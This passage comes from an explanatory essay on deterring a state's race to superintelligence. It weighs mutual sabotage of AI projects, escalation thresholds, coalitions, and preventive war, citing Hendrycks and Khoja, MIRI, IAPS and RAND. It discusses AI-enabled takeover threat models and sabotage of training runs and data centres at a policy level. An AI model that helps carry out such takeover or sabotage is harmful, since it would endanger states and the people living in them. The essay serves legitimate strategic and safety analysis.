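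Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and that by most projections they would have months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also say that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous even without their proposal. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that deterrence fails if nobody can see the project. IAPS adds that a government may have good information and still misjudge it. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might know exactly what an American company was doing and not be alarmed.

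**Rivals must know what would provoke an attack.** Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack and everyone would know if someone had crossed it. A state could approach full automation in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. MIRI also considers the line dangerously late, since a state might gain a decisive advantage very soon after crossing it.

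Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and nobody seems willing to test the threshold. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a rival that it was close to provoking a stronger response.

At Anthropic, for example, AI took over a much larger share of research between March and August 2026, but no single day in that period was an obvious moment for a foreign government to intervene. MIRI would set the threshold for intervention much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could more easily check whether that threshold had been crossed, but enforcing it would delay many benefits of AI.

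**Sabotage must work.** Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. MIRI doubts that lesser attacks would achieve much, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI, and both carry on more slowly.

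Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect sabotage to only delay AI, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge data centres. Preparation also takes time, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that governments would be too slow to develop the necessary methods.

Sabotage that only delays a project may be enough to prevent a takeover, because rivals need only catch up. It helps less if both sides sabotage each other equally, since the gap between them may then stay the same. Delay is also much less likely to deter a state from trying in the first place. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tries would have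 to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. Threatening the state's other assets would deter it more strongly, but would also bring the two sides closer to war.

**The conflict must stay limited.** Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of escalation means and to build data centres far from cities. Critics doubt that a nuclear power would treat missiles landing on its territory as one step in an orderly sequence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would dramatically change relations between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about AI projects becoming so secure that only missiles could stop them. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most dangerous AI was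 being trained there.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps would at least give each side several chances to back down. This argument supports cyberattacks better than missile strikes, because a government can deny or overlook a sabotaged training run.

### How likely sabotage is to delay the leader

In IAPS's review of the debate, Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would attack American AI projects, and 60% likely that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they illustrate how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each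 of its steps is more likely than not.

RAND researchers have suggested relying less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Extending resilience to power grids and military networks would lengthen a leader's conversion time, even if nobody noticed the leader's advance. In the software example, adding five weeks to the break-in would make the takeover fail. But protection against today's attacks might not work against those of a far more capable AI.

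### Coalitions against the leader

States have often joined forces against a power that threatened to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI gave its owner no decisive strategic advantage, the other nations could at least avoid domination by acting together, and might catch up later. But they would have to join forces in time.

Coalitions can form quickly when the danger is obvious. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help each other on 12 July, despite decades of hostility. But by then Germany had conquered much of Europe, and the two countries had large armies ready to fight. States facing an AI leader might have no comparable event to unite them, and they might have prepared for the wrong kind of conflict.

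Each member also has a reason to let others make the sacrifices, or to accept a share of the leader's wealth for staying neutral. Suppose ten countries can supply a part the leader needs, and each has a 90% chance of joining an embargo. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is about 35%. A complete embargo is much more likely if one country controls the supply, as the Netherlands partly does for advanced chip-making machines. In Sytsma's economic simulations, restrictions of this kind prevented more very large gaps between leader and follower when the follower acted early.

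A coalition would therefore help most against a leader that had to build factories and move weapons, because the coalition's members would have months or years to see the threat and organise. If the leader needed only software, the members would have a few weeks, and many of them would probably be running the same vulnerable programs.

### Whether fear would start a war early

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to fight before that happens. Rendall and colleagues point out that this fear has sometimes led states to start preventive wars, but they give several reasons why AI might not lead to one. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by attacking the other over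 research that looked harmless.

These reasons fit into a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination if nobody stops it, and $q$ the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let $D$ be the loss from being dominated and $W$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

$$pqD>W$$

Suppose that early on, the rival's project has a 30% chance of leading to domination ($p = 0.3$), because nobody knows how far it will get, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it ($q = 0.5$). An attack is then worthwhile if it would do the attacker less than 15% of the harm that domination would. A few months later, $p$ has risen to 0.9, but the rival is better protected and $q$ has fallen to 0.1, so the limit is 9%. A frightened state would therefore have more reason to attack early, before it had good evidence of the danger.

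An attacker would probably lose far more than 15% of $D$ in a nuclear war, but might lose very little by secretly spoiling a training run. On these figures, early sabotage is much more likely than early war. But sabotage could lead to war, especially if the victim can't tell a limited attack on its AI from preparations for a larger one.

Governments may also misjudge each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two countries could each believe they would win. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict could start for other reasons and spread to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best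 models.

A leader could make an attack on it less tempting if it could promise not to use its advantage. In IAPS's review, Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself that much. The promise would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors could check that the United States was using no other AI.
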